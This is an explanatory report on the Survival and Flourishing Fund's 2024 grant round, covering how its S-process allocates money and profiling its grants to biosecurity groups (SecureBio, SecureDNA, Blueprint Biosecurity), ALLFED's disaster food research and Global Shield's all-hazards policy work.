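# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grants for biosecurity and other risks outside AI

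## How the 2024 round worked and how much went outside AI

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for organisations that work on humanity's long-term prospects. SFF, which describes itself as a "virtual fund", gathers applications, invites a changing group of independent assessors to judge them, and recommends grants for donors to make. In its largest round of 2024, it recommended $19.01 million to 80 recipients, all of it from the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn. Most of that money went to work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. A smaller part went to biosecurity (protection against natural and engineered pandemics), feeding people after a global disaster, and preparing for catastrophes regardless of their cause.

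Tallinn co-founded Skype and put his earnings into technology start-ups. One was DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought, and Fortune (2020) traces his fear that superhuman AI could destroy humanity to that investment. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which studies threats of human extinction from any source. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million of his money, which came through a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. *Jaan Tallinn’s 2024 philanthropy overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants for 2024, so a round of $19.01 million equals a little over a third of his giving that year. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* records two smaller SFF channels that year, which are not part of the $19.01 million: a $4.1 million round for security hardware in AI chips, and an Initiative Committee that makes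 grants without waiting for applications.

### From application to grant

Applicants had to submit three forms by 1 July 2024, including a request for a speculation grant, a quick early grant from a separate group of people whom SFF calls Speculators. Such grants had existed before, but SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) made the request compulsory for the first time. The Speculators had until 17 July to decide. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and one of the round's assessors, writes in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024) that an application entered the round if the Speculators granted it $10,000 or more. The assessors could also look at applications that fell short of that amount, but they did not have to.

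The Speculators had a reason to choose grants that the next round's assessors would value, because those assessments affected how much money went back into their budgets. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, puts the number of Speculators at about 40 and gives an example. A Speculator with $200,000 gives $50,000 to an institute, which leaves $150,000. The next round's assessors then judge that the $50,000 did as much good as the best $33,000 in the round. If Tallinn has decided to refill budgets at three times that value, the Speculator gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 to give.

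This could work against a cause that the assessors care less about, since a Speculator who wants a bigger budget does better by backing the assessors' favourites. The effect is probably modest, because a ticket costs $10,000 out of a typical budget of $400,000 and SFF tells Speculators that they are free to fund things unlikely to be valued in the round. But SFF's announcement of the results lists only recipients, so an outsider cannot tell how many biosecurity groups applied and were eliminated at this step.

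Twelve assessors, called Recommenders, then read the remaining applications in three tracks. The Main Track had six Recommenders and worked the way SFF always had. The Freedom and Fairness Tracks were new, with three Recommenders each, and SFF defined both largely by reference to AI. The Freedom Track was to look for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track for ways to spread AI's benefits and the power over it. No track was dedicated to biosecurity or any other catastrophic risk, but every eligible application went to all three tracks, and every Recommender had to at least skim it. When Zvi asked how heavily the Freedom Track should weigh freedom, he was told to give it some weight, but not to the exclusion of everything else.

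Zvi had little time to judge well over 100 applications, and could discuss them only with the other two members of the same track, in three or four three-hour meetings. Zvi read most applications once and looked selectively at the supporting documents. Zvi felt most confident when there was one signal that was hard to fake, such as a trusted person on the project or an easily verified achievement, but conceded that relying on such signals favours insiders.

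Each Recommender produced a marginal value function for each applicant, giving the value of the next dollar to that organisation based on how much it already had. In earlier rounds, Recommenders set only the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further funding had no value, and the curve in between. In 2024 they could draw the function as a series of straight lines. They could therefore indicate that a group's first $100,000 was urgent and anything beyond it nearly worthless, which left small groups less disadvantaged alongside one that had asked for half a million.

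Tallinn made the same kind of judgement about the Recommenders, rather than the applicants. He stated how much he valued deferring to each Recommender and how that value changed as the Recommender's budget grew. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) simulates what more money would have done, dividing the extra budget among the Recommenders in proportion to these valuations. SFF calls the method the S-process, short for "simulation process", because the Recommenders and the donor can rerun the division many times while they adjust their numbers.

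The software divides the money by cycling through the Recommenders. At each turn, it moves $1,000 from one Recommender's budget to the applicant that Recommender values most at that point, taking into account everything the applicant has received so far. It stops when the budgets are empty. Tallinn could then make some final adjustments.

### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers. Two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $4,000 to give and three applicants to choose from. The table shows how much each Recommender values an applicant's first $1,000. Each value drops by 10 for every $1,000 the applicant receives from either Recommender, until it reaches zero.

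| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research group | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| AI policy group | 85 | 65 | 75 |
| Biosecurity group | 0 | 80 | 40 |

On average the biosecurity group comes last by a wide margin. Ana would not give it a cent. The turns go like this:

| Turn | Who gives | Value of the next $1,000 to research / policy / biosecurity | Money goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 100 / 85 / 0 | AI research |
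| 2 | Ben | 50 / 65 / 80 | Biosecurity |
| 3 | Ana | 90 / 85 / 0 | AI research |
| 4 | Ben | 40 / 65 / 70 | Biosecurity |
| 5 | Ana | 80 / 85 / 0 | AI policy |
| 6 | Ben | 40 / 55 / 60 | Biosecurity |
| 7 | Ana | 80 / 75 / 0 | AI research |
| 8 | Ben | 30 / 55 / 50 | AI policy |

The biosecurity group ends with $3,000, as much as the AI research group and more than the AI policy group. Ana's zero did not reduce that amount, because Ana's opinion governs only Ana's money. By turn 8, the biosecurity group had received enough that Ben preferred to fund the AI policy group.

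If a single assessor allocated the whole $8,000 using the average of the two sets of values, the two AI groups would get $4,000 each and the biosecurity group would get nothing. The last $1,000 would go to the policy group because its average value there is 45, compared with 40 for the biosecurity group.

Zvi concludes that an applicant mostly needs "a champion or champions". A champion's budget, which depends on Tallinn's weighting, matters as much as the champion's opinion. If the donor had trusted Ben less and given Ana $6,000 and Ben $2,000, the biosecurity group would have ended with $2,000.

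Alongside the twelve human assessors, SFF ran a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated assessor that had its own budget and used the equal-weighted average of all their valuations. This meant that someone who would never have funded a group could still direct a little money to it by giving it a lukewarm rating. For this reason, Zvi rated even applicants that had no chance of a grant from Zvi's own budget.

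### The totals and the figures in brackets

SFF had expected to hand out between $5 million and $15 million. It recommended $19.01 million, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), in four parts:

| Source of the recommendation | Amount | SFF's advance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six Recommenders) | $11.78 million | $3–10 million |
| Freedom Track (three) | $3.29 million | $1–3 million |
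| Fairness Track (three) | $2.26 million | $1–3 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $1.69 million | none given |

The parts add up to $0.01 million more than the total because of rounding. Main Track Recommenders had considerably more to allocate on average, at almost $2 million each, compared with $1.1 million for each member of the Freedom Track and $750,000 for each member of the Fairness Track. Tallinn did not have to divide the money evenly within a track, and SFF does not publish individual budgets.

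SFF gives a second total of $19.86 million, the amount it expected to distribute. The totals differ because of speculation grants. SFF deducts what a Speculator has already paid an organisation from what the Recommenders recommend, but if the Speculator paid more than that, the organisation keeps the excess. These excesses add $0.85 million.

Most lines of the published table carry a second figure in brackets. SecureBio, one of the biosecurity groups, has "$254,000 ($30,000)". The bracketed amounts don't come on top of the main figures, so SecureBio was not to get $284,000, although SFF's note on the brackets uses the phrase "additional funding". The bracketed figures add up to about $4.83 million, and adding them to $19.01 million would give $23.84 million, far above SFF's own total.

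The totals match if the bracketed figures are instead speculation grants already paid. Counting each one only up to the size of the recommendation beside it gives $3.99 million, the amount SFF reports as recommended and already distributed. In seven lines the bracketed figure is larger than the recommendation, and the surplus comes to $0.85 million, which also matches SFF's report. SFF's running list of all its grants supports this reading too. It shows $210,000 for the Effective Institutions Project, which had a recommendation of $145,000 and $210,000 in brackets. So SecureBio's total was $254,000, of which it already had $30,000.

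### Counting the money outside AI

SFF does not label its grants by cause, so any figure for the share outside AI depends on how someone classifies them. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which analyses the following year's round, offers a reasonable method. It gives a minimum and a maximum for each cause. The minimum counts only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly or wholly on that cause. The maximum adds the full grant of every other organisation that does some work on it.

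Fourteen of the fund's 2024 grants are relevant to this report. Seven went to organisations that work mainly on a catastrophic risk other than AI, or on catastrophes in general. The other seven went to organisations that work on both AI and other catastrophic risks.

| Recipient | Field | Recommended | Of which already paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biosecurity | $254,000 | $30,000 |
| SecureDNA | Biosecurity | $128,000 | $20,000 |
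| Blueprint Biosecurity | Biosecurity | $78,000 | $15,000 |
| *Biosecurity groups* | | *$460,000 (2.4%)* | *$65,000* |
| Global Shield | Policy on all catastrophes | $424,000 | $20,000 |
| Sentinel | Early warning | $131,000 | $10,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | Food resilience | $113,000 | $10,000 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Research on all catastrophes | $53,000 | $10,000 |
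| *Low estimate: the seven above* | | *$1,181,000 (6.2%)* | *$115,000* |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Mixed: policy | $1,083,000 | $110,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Mixed: advice to donors | $522,000 | $10,000 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Mixed: policy | $364,000 | $20,000 |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Mixed: law | $278,000 | $10,000 |
| Langsikt | Mixed: policy | $199,000 | $10,000 |
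| Good Ancestors Policy | Mixed: policy | $171,000 | $10,000 |
| Pour Demain | Mixed: policy | $70,000 | $10,000 |
| *High estimate: all fourteen* | | *$3,868,000 (20.3%)* | *$295,000* |

The percentages are shares of the $19.01 million. None of the fourteen recipients had a speculation grant larger than its recommendation, so their amounts are the same in the $19.86 million total, and the low estimate falls to 5.9% of it and the high estimate to 19.5%. The average grant in the round was about $238,000, and only SecureBio and Global Shield among the first seven recipients got more. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund together received $2.77 million, more than twice the combined total for those seven.

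The high estimate is an upper limit, and the true figure is very likely well below it. It assumes, for example, that none of the money for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience paid for work on AI. SFF recommended all fourteen grants as general support, which recipients may spend on any of their work, so the grant terms don't show how much went to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* uses the average of the minimum and maximum as its best guess. That left little room for error for biosecurity in 2025, when the range was only $2.25 million to $2.88 million. For 2024 the same method gives about $2.5 million, or 13%, but the money for organizations that also work on AI is more than twice the rest, so the average rests mostly on a guess that half of that money went to AI.

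Several of the classifications are debatable, and two of them affect the estimates. Global Shield accounts for over a third of the low estimate, but it works on all kinds of catastrophic risk, including AI. Classifying it as mixed would reduce the low estimate to $757,000, or 4.0%. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience accounts for 40% of the money classified as mixed. Without it, the high estimate would be $2.79 million, or just under 15%.

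The other classification choices matter less. Sentinel watches for emerging threats, including pandemics, and counting it as a biosecurity group would raise the biosecurity total from $460,000 to $591,000. SecureBio tests AI models for hazardous knowledge of biology, so even the strictest count of grants outside AI includes some AI work. Rethink Priorities, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Manifund and the Legal Safety Lab received $344,000 in total. Adding them to the mixed group would raise the upper estimate of the share outside AI to about 22%.

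Some grants funded neither AI work nor preparation for disasters. The Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, received $119,000, and the Recommenders put $42,000 towards *Palladium*, a political magazine. Neither estimate includes these grants.

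## The biosecurity grants: SecureBio, SecureDNA and Blueprint Biosecurity

The three biosecurity groups work on different stages of the same problem. Someone who wants to start a pandemic has to obtain a pathogen, which then has to spread from person to person. SecureDNA makes the first step harder with software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. SecureBio tries to detect outbreaks early by sequencing wastewater. Blueprint Biosecurity promotes equipment that blocks infection whatever the pathogen is, such as germicidal lamps and better masks.

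The three organizations' funding also came from different parts of the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $134,000 for SecureBio from the Main Track, $99,000 from the Freedom Track and $22,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. SecureDNA got $100,000 of its $128,000 from the Main Track. Blueprint's entire $78,000 came from the Freedom Track. It got nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, so its grant came from strong support by one or more recommenders rather than broad support.

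### SecureBio and the search for unknown pathogens

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist known for his work on gene drives (genetic changes that spread themselves through wild populations), founded SecureBio. Its programme follows *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper Esvelt wrote for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Esvelt expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause a pandemic single-handedly. "Delay" means slowing the spread of that ability, for example by screening DNA orders. "Detect" means noticing an outbreak before it is widespread. "Defend" means physically blocking transmission rather than relying on new vaccines, which SecureBio considers too slow and expensive to depend on against an unknown disease.

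By the time of the SFF grant, SecureBio had narrowed its work mostly to detection and testing AI models. It had finished its work on germicidal light in 2023, and SecureDNA was becoming independent.

Most disease surveillance looks for particular germs. A PCR test, like those used for COVID-19, copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure, so it finds only what its designers chose. Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample. It can detect even novel or engineered organisms, but it has historically been slower and more expensive, according to the Center for Health Security's *Genomic surveillance* (2026). SecureBio's *Metagenomics* illustrates the drawback of relying on targeted tests with an mpox outbreak that began in September 2023. Scientists identified the strain four months later, and the first validated PCR test for it appeared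 in August 2024.

SecureBio's partners collect sewage, and laboratories extract the genetic material and read about a billion pairs of short fragments per sample. Software identifies familiar viruses by comparing the fragments with known genomes. To detect unfamiliar ones, SecureBio develops software that recognises when a pathogen makes up a growing share of the fragments from week to week, which happens as it spreads. Another clue is a fragment that joins part of a known virus to foreign genetic material, which may be a sign of genetic engineering.

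Detecting viruses by sequencing wastewater is difficult because very little of what is in sewage comes from the viruses of interest. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes how its researchers estimate how much sequencing is needed. They compare a virus's share of the sequenced fragments with public health estimates of how many people have it, and from this infer RA(1%), the share of fragments that would come from the virus if 1% of people had it.

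Suppose RA(1%) is one in ten million, an invented figure. If one person in 10,000 has the virus, about one in a billion fragment pairs should come from it, so a sample of a billion pairs would contain roughly one. To expect a hundred, the laboratory would have to sequence a hundred times as many pairs or wait until the outbreak was a hundred times larger.

SecureBio and several university laboratories now run a wastewater monitoring network called CASPER. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states, covering 13 million people. The network's readings for SARS-CoV-2, influenza A and RSV followed the trends in targeted wastewater tests and clinical data.

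CASPER has also found rarer infections. According to SecureBio (2026), it once detected measles from a single case in an area of more than a million people, and had detected measles 21 times by March 2026. It also found mumps near an international airport that exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so the source was probably a recently vaccinated traveller. The *2025 annual report* (2026) of Lungfish, a group with more than twenty wastewater sites, describes measles detections in two states before anyone had reported a case to the health authorities.

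These are good results, but they are for known viruses, so they are indirect evidence that the network would catch a new one. SecureBio also concedes that it can't state the network's sensitivity to measles until it knows how many cases in the monitored areas it missed.

Wastewater monitoring is particularly poor at detecting respiratory viruses, since some leave very few fragments in wastewater. SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning* presents nasal swabs as a complement, because many of these viruses are easy to find in an infected person's nose. Field workers in Boston had collected over 16,000 swabs by March 2026, and the laboratory sequences them in pools rather than one by one.

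Speed is the other problem. In August 2026 SecureBio announced $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns part of OpenAI, to cut the time from sample to usable result from fourteen days to three. The fastest result by March had taken seven days. If infections doubled every four days, a warning eleven days earlier would come when there were about one-seventh as many infections. Most of the planned improvement comes from transport, automation and data handling, which makes the goal more believable than one that depended on a scientific breakthrough.

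A fast warning helps only if someone acts on it, and SecureBio's network can't ensure that by itself. The Center for Health Security (2026) argues that governments must put decision rules, staff and response plans in place alongside the detection technology, or they may end up with only an expensive source of data.

### How much of SecureBio is AI work

SecureBio's other division measures whether AI models could help someone misuse biology. Its best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, compares models with human virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work. SecureBio reported in August 2026 that the leading models outscored every expert it had tested in that expert's own field.

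Later tests have models perform tasks as well as answer questions. *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a note that SecureBio's executive director Ben Mueller published with Donoughe, describes a suite of laboratory-related tasks on which biologists with PhDs averaged 24% and the leading models matched or beat them. In one check, a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following a protocol written by an AI. Donoughe, who led the AI division until 2026, points out that the usual way of building such tests stops working once models outperform the experts who write the answers.

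A high score on the tests doesn't show how much more likely an attack has become, which Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call an open question in *SecureBio AI*. But every leading AI company has cited the tests in its safety documents, and the developers of several models used SecureBio's lists of dangerous topics to filter training data.

So some of the $254,000 probably paid for AI safety work. The best available figure is from January 2024, when SecureBio told the donor advisers at SoGive that its AI work cost $700,000 per six months, or $1.4 million a year at that rate. Impala's *SECUREBIO INC*, which draws on tax filings, puts SecureBio's 2024 spending at $4.25 million, so the AI work would be about a third of the total. If the SFF grant was split the same way, roughly $84,000 of it went to AI work.

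The real share could be higher or lower. According to SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio*, the group expected to scale back its AI work from April 2024 unless it found more money. But it also named AI as the area where an additional donation would do the most good, so extra unrestricted money may well have gone there. The one-third figure also applies only to 2024. The 2023 tax filing, reproduced in Intellispect's *Securebio Inc*, describes programmes for SecureDNA, wastewater and germicidal light, but none for AI. The AI team tripled its headcount in 2025.

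SecureBio had several larger supporters. Grantable's *Securebio Inc* lists $1.93 million in 2023 and 2024 from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. It also lists $1.16 million from the Aphorism Foundation and $890,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Even so, the wastewater team publicly appealed for money on 18 November 2024, according to SecureBio's index of posts. In February 2025 the team received another $3.43 million, listed under its old name in Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory*.

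The AI division now earns money from the companies whose models it tests, through licences and evaluation projects. The OpenAI Foundation's grant adds another connection to one of those companies. As safeguards, SecureBio's two divisions have separate leadership and budgets, and the grant can be spent only on detection and doesn't limit what SecureBio publishes. These measures address direct control but don't remove the incentive to stay on good terms with a large funder.

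### SecureDNA and the screening of DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it. Short pieces can arrive within 24 hours and gene-length ones in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), by EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists. The same service could supply someone who wants to build a dangerous virus. A company that screens its orders checks whether the customer is legitimate and whether the requested sequence resembles a known hazard. If something looks wrong, staff can ask for an explanation or refuse the order.

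SecureDNA offers free software for the sequence check. It works for companies that take orders and for benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA. Customers want their orders kept private because they may contain valuable inventions, and the list of hazards should not circulate freely either, so the software encrypts both before comparing them.

In simplified form, the company's computer cuts an order into pieces and turns each piece into a number, x. It picks a random number r, raises x to that power and sends only the result, xʳ, to SecureDNA's key servers. Each server holds part of a secret key k, so none can use it alone. Together they raise xʳ to the power k and return xʳᵏ. The company's computer removes r, which leaves xᵏ, and sends this to a database that stores every hazard h as hᵏ. If xᵏ equals one of the stored values, the piece matches a hazard.

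With x = 2, r = 3 and k = 5, the servers receive 8 and return 8⁵, or 32,768. The cube root of that is 32, which is 2⁵, the disguised form of 2. Anyone could work backwards from numbers this small. The real system uses arithmetic that is impractical to reverse without the secret numbers, so the servers don't learn the order and the customer doesn't learn the list.

SecureDNA was still a SecureBio project in 2023, when it released an early version of its software and tested it with major manufacturers and with synthesis companies in the United States and China. SecureBio paid four software contractors about $797,000 that year, probably much of it for SecureDNA, its largest software project. SecureDNA has since become an independent Swiss foundation. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* counts its software among several new screening tools that have made DNA synthesis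 more secure.

A free tool removes cost as a reason not to screen, but suppliers still have to use it. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, introduced voluntary screening in 2009, and the US health department issued guidance in 2010. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a 2024 framework under which federally funded organisations were to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework in May 2025.

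A rule about federally funded buyers doesn't cover purely private sales. In January 2026, Hovde, Weathers and Franz were still arguing in *Competitive Compliance* for a screening requirement that would cover every US supplier. They cite a British estimate of £3.50 in security benefits for each £1 spent and expect a similar ratio in the United States. The estimated benefits depend heavily on how likely a rare attack is, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The argument that a uniform rule stops careless firms from undercutting careful ones doesn't depend on the ratio.

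In *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues describe screening as central to biosecurity policy in the United States, the European Union, Britain and New Zealand. But they found public signs of screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. They attribute much of the gap in poorer countries to governments that have not yet taken up the issue, rather than to opposition.

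### Blueprint Biosecurity and physical defences

Blueprint Biosecurity works on the "defend" part of the problem. It studies a promising defence, identifies what prevents its widespread use, and publishes a plan, or "blueprint", for removing those obstacles. Founders Pledge's *Blueprint Biosecurity* explains that the plans are meant to show researchers, government agencies and donors what work each needs to do. Jake Swett, Blueprint Biosecurity's executive director, previously helped lead a US commission's proposal for a large national biodefence programme.

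Its main subject so far is far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light. Conventional germicidal lamps can injure skin and eyes, so building managers shine them near the ceiling or in empty rooms. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, typically 222 nanometres, and the dead outer layer of the skin and the tear film over the eye absorb most of it before it reaches living cells. Airborne viruses and bacteria are too small to have such a protective layer. If the light is as safe as this suggests, lamps could clean the air continuously while people are in the room.

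In an experiment in a room-sized chamber, far-UVC removed live airborne bacteria as quickly as replacing all the air 184 times an hour would. US health authorities recommend at least five air changes an hour. The result may not hold in a school or an office, where furniture blocks the light and people move around. Cleaner air in one room also doesn't translate directly into fewer infections, because people catch diseases at home and on the bus too.

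Blueprint Biosecurity's *Blueprint for Far-UVC* (2025) lists what researchers still need to establish, including the light's biological effects, the best way to install lamps and how well they work in real buildings. It also lists indoor air quality, because far-UVC produces ozone, which irritates the lungs. Founders Pledge had expected the plan earlier, in autumn 2024.

Far-UVC is promising, but there is not yet good evidence that it prevents illness in everyday use. The most useful evidence would be a trial that puts working lamps in some buildings and not in others, then counts infections. SecureBio designed a clinical study of far-UVC in 2023 but decided it lacked the resources to run it. Blueprint has since invited proposals for such research. In *Request for feedback on FIR EOI far-UVC protocol*, a prospective applicant to Blueprint's Far-UVC for Infection Reduction programme proposes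 nasal swabs as the main measure.

Blueprint also works on protective equipment for a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues argue in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* that people will need equipment that reliably blocks transmission. This matters most for those who keep food, water and electricity flowing, because they can't stay at home. One candidate is the reusable rubber respirator already common in industry, which seals better than a loose mask and doesn't need daily replacement. Governments can also stockpile these respirators before anyone knows what the disease will be, which is an advantage over vaccines.

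By 2026 Blueprint had also moved into detection. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter for groups in the field, announced Blueprint's first call for research on finding unknown pathogens. Blueprint's *Pathogen Agnostic Biothreat Detection RFP* asks for modelling that would help make sequencing a trusted part of early warning and refers applicants to SecureBio's swab programme.

### Small grants beside large ones

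Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, supported both SecureBio and Blueprint in 2024. Its *SecureBio — General Support* records $4 million over three years, awarded in November 2024. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists $900,000 in general support for Blueprint that year. The only figure for Blueprint's spending comes from *Blueprint Biosecurity*, a page on the machine-written reference site Longterm Wiki, and is less certain than SecureBio's.

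| | SFF grant | Open Philanthropy grant | Annual spending | SFF grant as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $254,000 | $4,000,000 over three years | $4.25 million (2024) | 6% |
| Blueprint Biosecurity | $78,000 | $900,000 | $566,000 (2023) | 14% |

Small unrestricted grants can still be useful, because much of the money from larger grants is restricted to a specific purpose. SecureBio, for example, couldn't have spent the $3.43 million for wastewater on AI tests. Its AI team began without a dedicated funder and relied on the organisation's general funds into early 2024, before the Virology Capabilities Test existed. General funds can also cover salaries between large grants, or an experiment too uncertain to describe in an application.

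Nobody can trace what the SFF money achieved. Open Philanthropy's $4 million was also unrestricted, and SecureBio's income in 2024 exceeded its spending by $3.07 million, twelve times the SFF grant. Some of that surplus may be funding for later years that the accounts count as 2024 income, but it is still hard to argue that any one project depended on SFF's $254,000. Blueprint had about $2 million in assets at the end of 2023, so the same doubt applies to its grant.

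SecureDNA's grant probably has the strongest case for a noticeable effect. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on DNA synthesis security. In a field that small, $128,000 could pay for one more engineer for perhaps a year.

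## Grants for food resilience, early warning and policy on all catastrophes

The three biosecurity groups all prepare for pandemics. Most of the other money outside AI went to groups that prepare for several kinds of disaster. One reason to prepare for them together is that different disasters can cause the same damage. A nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption and an asteroid impact could all ruin harvests by dimming the sun.

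### ALLFED and food after a global disaster

David Denkenberger, an engineer at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and Ray Taylor founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) in 2017. ALLFED plans for two situations. In one, soot or dust high in the atmosphere blocks sunlight for years and crops fail across much of the world. In the other, farms run short of supplies because electricity and industry have broken down, perhaps after a cyberattack or because workers stay home during an extreme pandemic.

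ALLFED's researchers have studied many ways to make up for lost harvests. ALLFED (2025) reports that in a simulation of a severe nuclear winter, changing which crops farmers grow in each place roughly doubled world food production in the worst years. ALLFED has also studied microbial protein and, in more detail, seaweed.

Seaweed farming needs little more than ropes, poles and boats. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, Jehn, Dingal and colleagues (2024) combined a growth model for one edible species with climate simulations of nuclear winter. In the simulations, the seaweed still grew in tropical oceans, and it grew better after larger wars because stronger mixing of the water brought up more nutrients. They estimated that within 9 to 14 months farms could supply the equivalent of 45% of the world's demand for human food, limited mainly by how fast people could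 build them.

People would get much less than 45% of their food directly from seaweed. According to IFLScience's *Hope You Like Seaweed*, it would replace 15% of human food, 10% of animal feed and 50% of biofuel. Replacing feed and fuel leaves more crops for people to eat.

ALLFED's next seaweed paper, *Seaweed cultivation* (Hinge, Grilo and colleagues, 2025), estimated the cost. It divided the world's suitable coastal waters into cells, estimated the yield in each, and picked the cheapest way to grow and dry seaweed there. In the model, a farm starts with 12 tonnes of wet seaweed per hectare and harvests at 36 tonnes. The 24 tonnes of growth contain about 2.6 tonnes of dry matter. Where seaweed grows by about 5% a day, each crop takes 96 days, partly because dense seaweed shades itself. That allows 3.8 harvests a year, or about 10 dry tonnes per hectare. At 15% a day, a crop takes 29 days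 and the annual yield rises to 33 dry tonnes per hectare.

The cheapest areas could produce a dry tonne of seaweed for $400 to $450. Producing enough to provide 10% of the world's calories would cost up to about $524 a tonne. At that price, a full day's calories for one person would cost a little over 60 cents before transport and shop costs, which is cheap for a world where most other food has become scarce.

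The obstacles are mostly practical. Reaching 10% would take over 15 million hectares of seaweed farms, more than 90 times the area farmed in 2015. In a nuclear winter, the air at most of the best sites would be too damp for air drying much of the time, so producers would need fuel equivalent to about 350 million tonnes of coal a year, or about 4% of what the world mines. Iodine and fibre also make it hard for people to get much more than 10% of their calories from seaweed without extra processing. The best sites are in the tropics, so feeding other regions would depend on trade.

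A nuclear war could disrupt the trade and the fuel supply. Another study in ALLFED's review estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure but reduce industrial output by 25%, because shortages would spread through supply chains. Producers could burn wood instead of coal, but Hinge and colleagues estimate that drying would then cost $350 to $550 a tonne, up from $200 to $250.

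The seaweed cost estimates also assume an extreme case of 150 million tonnes of soot reaching the upper atmosphere. In an appeal to donors, ALLFED (2025) gives about 30 million tonnes as its median estimate for a full-scale war between NATO and Russia. The colder climate would then cut crop yields by about 35%, and shortages of farm supplies by about another 20%. The seaweed papers are therefore better read as a test of the worst case than as a forecast. They make a good case that the sea could produce a useful amount of food, but a weaker case that a badly damaged world could build the farms within a year.

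In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) considers an even worse case, in which all farming stops at once and can't restart. Richards finds that at least some countries might still be able to make enough food before their stores ran out. For the United States, one of the best options would be edible bacteria that feed on natural gas, and the country's gas reserves could support its population for over five centuries. But if the disaster struck when food stores were at their yearly low, there might not be enough time to build the factories to produce the food.

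### ALLFED's finances since 2024

SFF, which had provided most of ALLFED's funding for years, recommended $113,000 for it in 2024. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger (2025) writes that ALLFED learned at the end of 2024 that it would get far less than it expected, and attributes this to SFF's shift towards AI safety. ALLFED asked for $800,000 over 2025 and warned that it would otherwise have to halve its budget. Open Philanthropy, which had never funded ALLFED, considered the appeal and decided it didn't fit its programmes.

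ALLFED reduced its team in June 2025. By November it had halved its staff and programmes, and it still needed about $400,000 beyond what it expected from major funders to keep its core team and main projects going for a year. In January 2026 it was looking for its first chief executive, to work 20 hours a week. AronM's *ALLFED is looking for a CEO* gives funding pressure as one reason for creating the post.

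ALLFED's 2025 job advert, *Fundraising Manager*, is calmer than the appeal and describes the charity's runway, the time before its money runs out, as healthy. Both accounts can be true, because cutting staff makes the remaining money last longer. The halved budget is better evidence than either, since a charity has reason to sound alarmed when appealing for money and reassuring when recruiting.

ALLFED released 16 research papers in 2025, the same number it submitted in 2024. Much of the work behind the 2025 papers probably came before the cuts, so the steady count doesn't show that the cuts were harmless. The bigger loss may be ALLFED's planned experiments, which would test some of its simulations by growing crops in chambers that imitate nuclear winter. ALLFED estimates that they would cost $100,000, slightly less than its 2024 grant from SFF.

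### Global Shield and the case for all-hazards policy

Governments would have to carry out ALLFED's plans, but they tend to prepare for threats one at a time. According to a commentary in Breaking Defense on the bill that became the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, US agencies handled catastrophic threats separately, with different priorities and resources, and the country had never had a coordinated assessment of them all or a plan for responding to one.

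Global Shield lobbies governments to fill such gaps. The argument for all-hazards policy is that very different disasters can knock out the same things, such as food, power, transport and government. A plan that keeps these running is useful whatever the cause, including one nobody predicted. No single department is responsible for such a plan, so it may never get written unless someone pushes for it.

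A draft New Zealand government briefing on long-term hazards is a recent example of the problem. Boyd and Wilson (2025) praise it for looking ahead but criticise it for concentrating on familiar local disasters. The briefing left out nuclear war, engineered pandemics and very large volcanic eruptions overseas.

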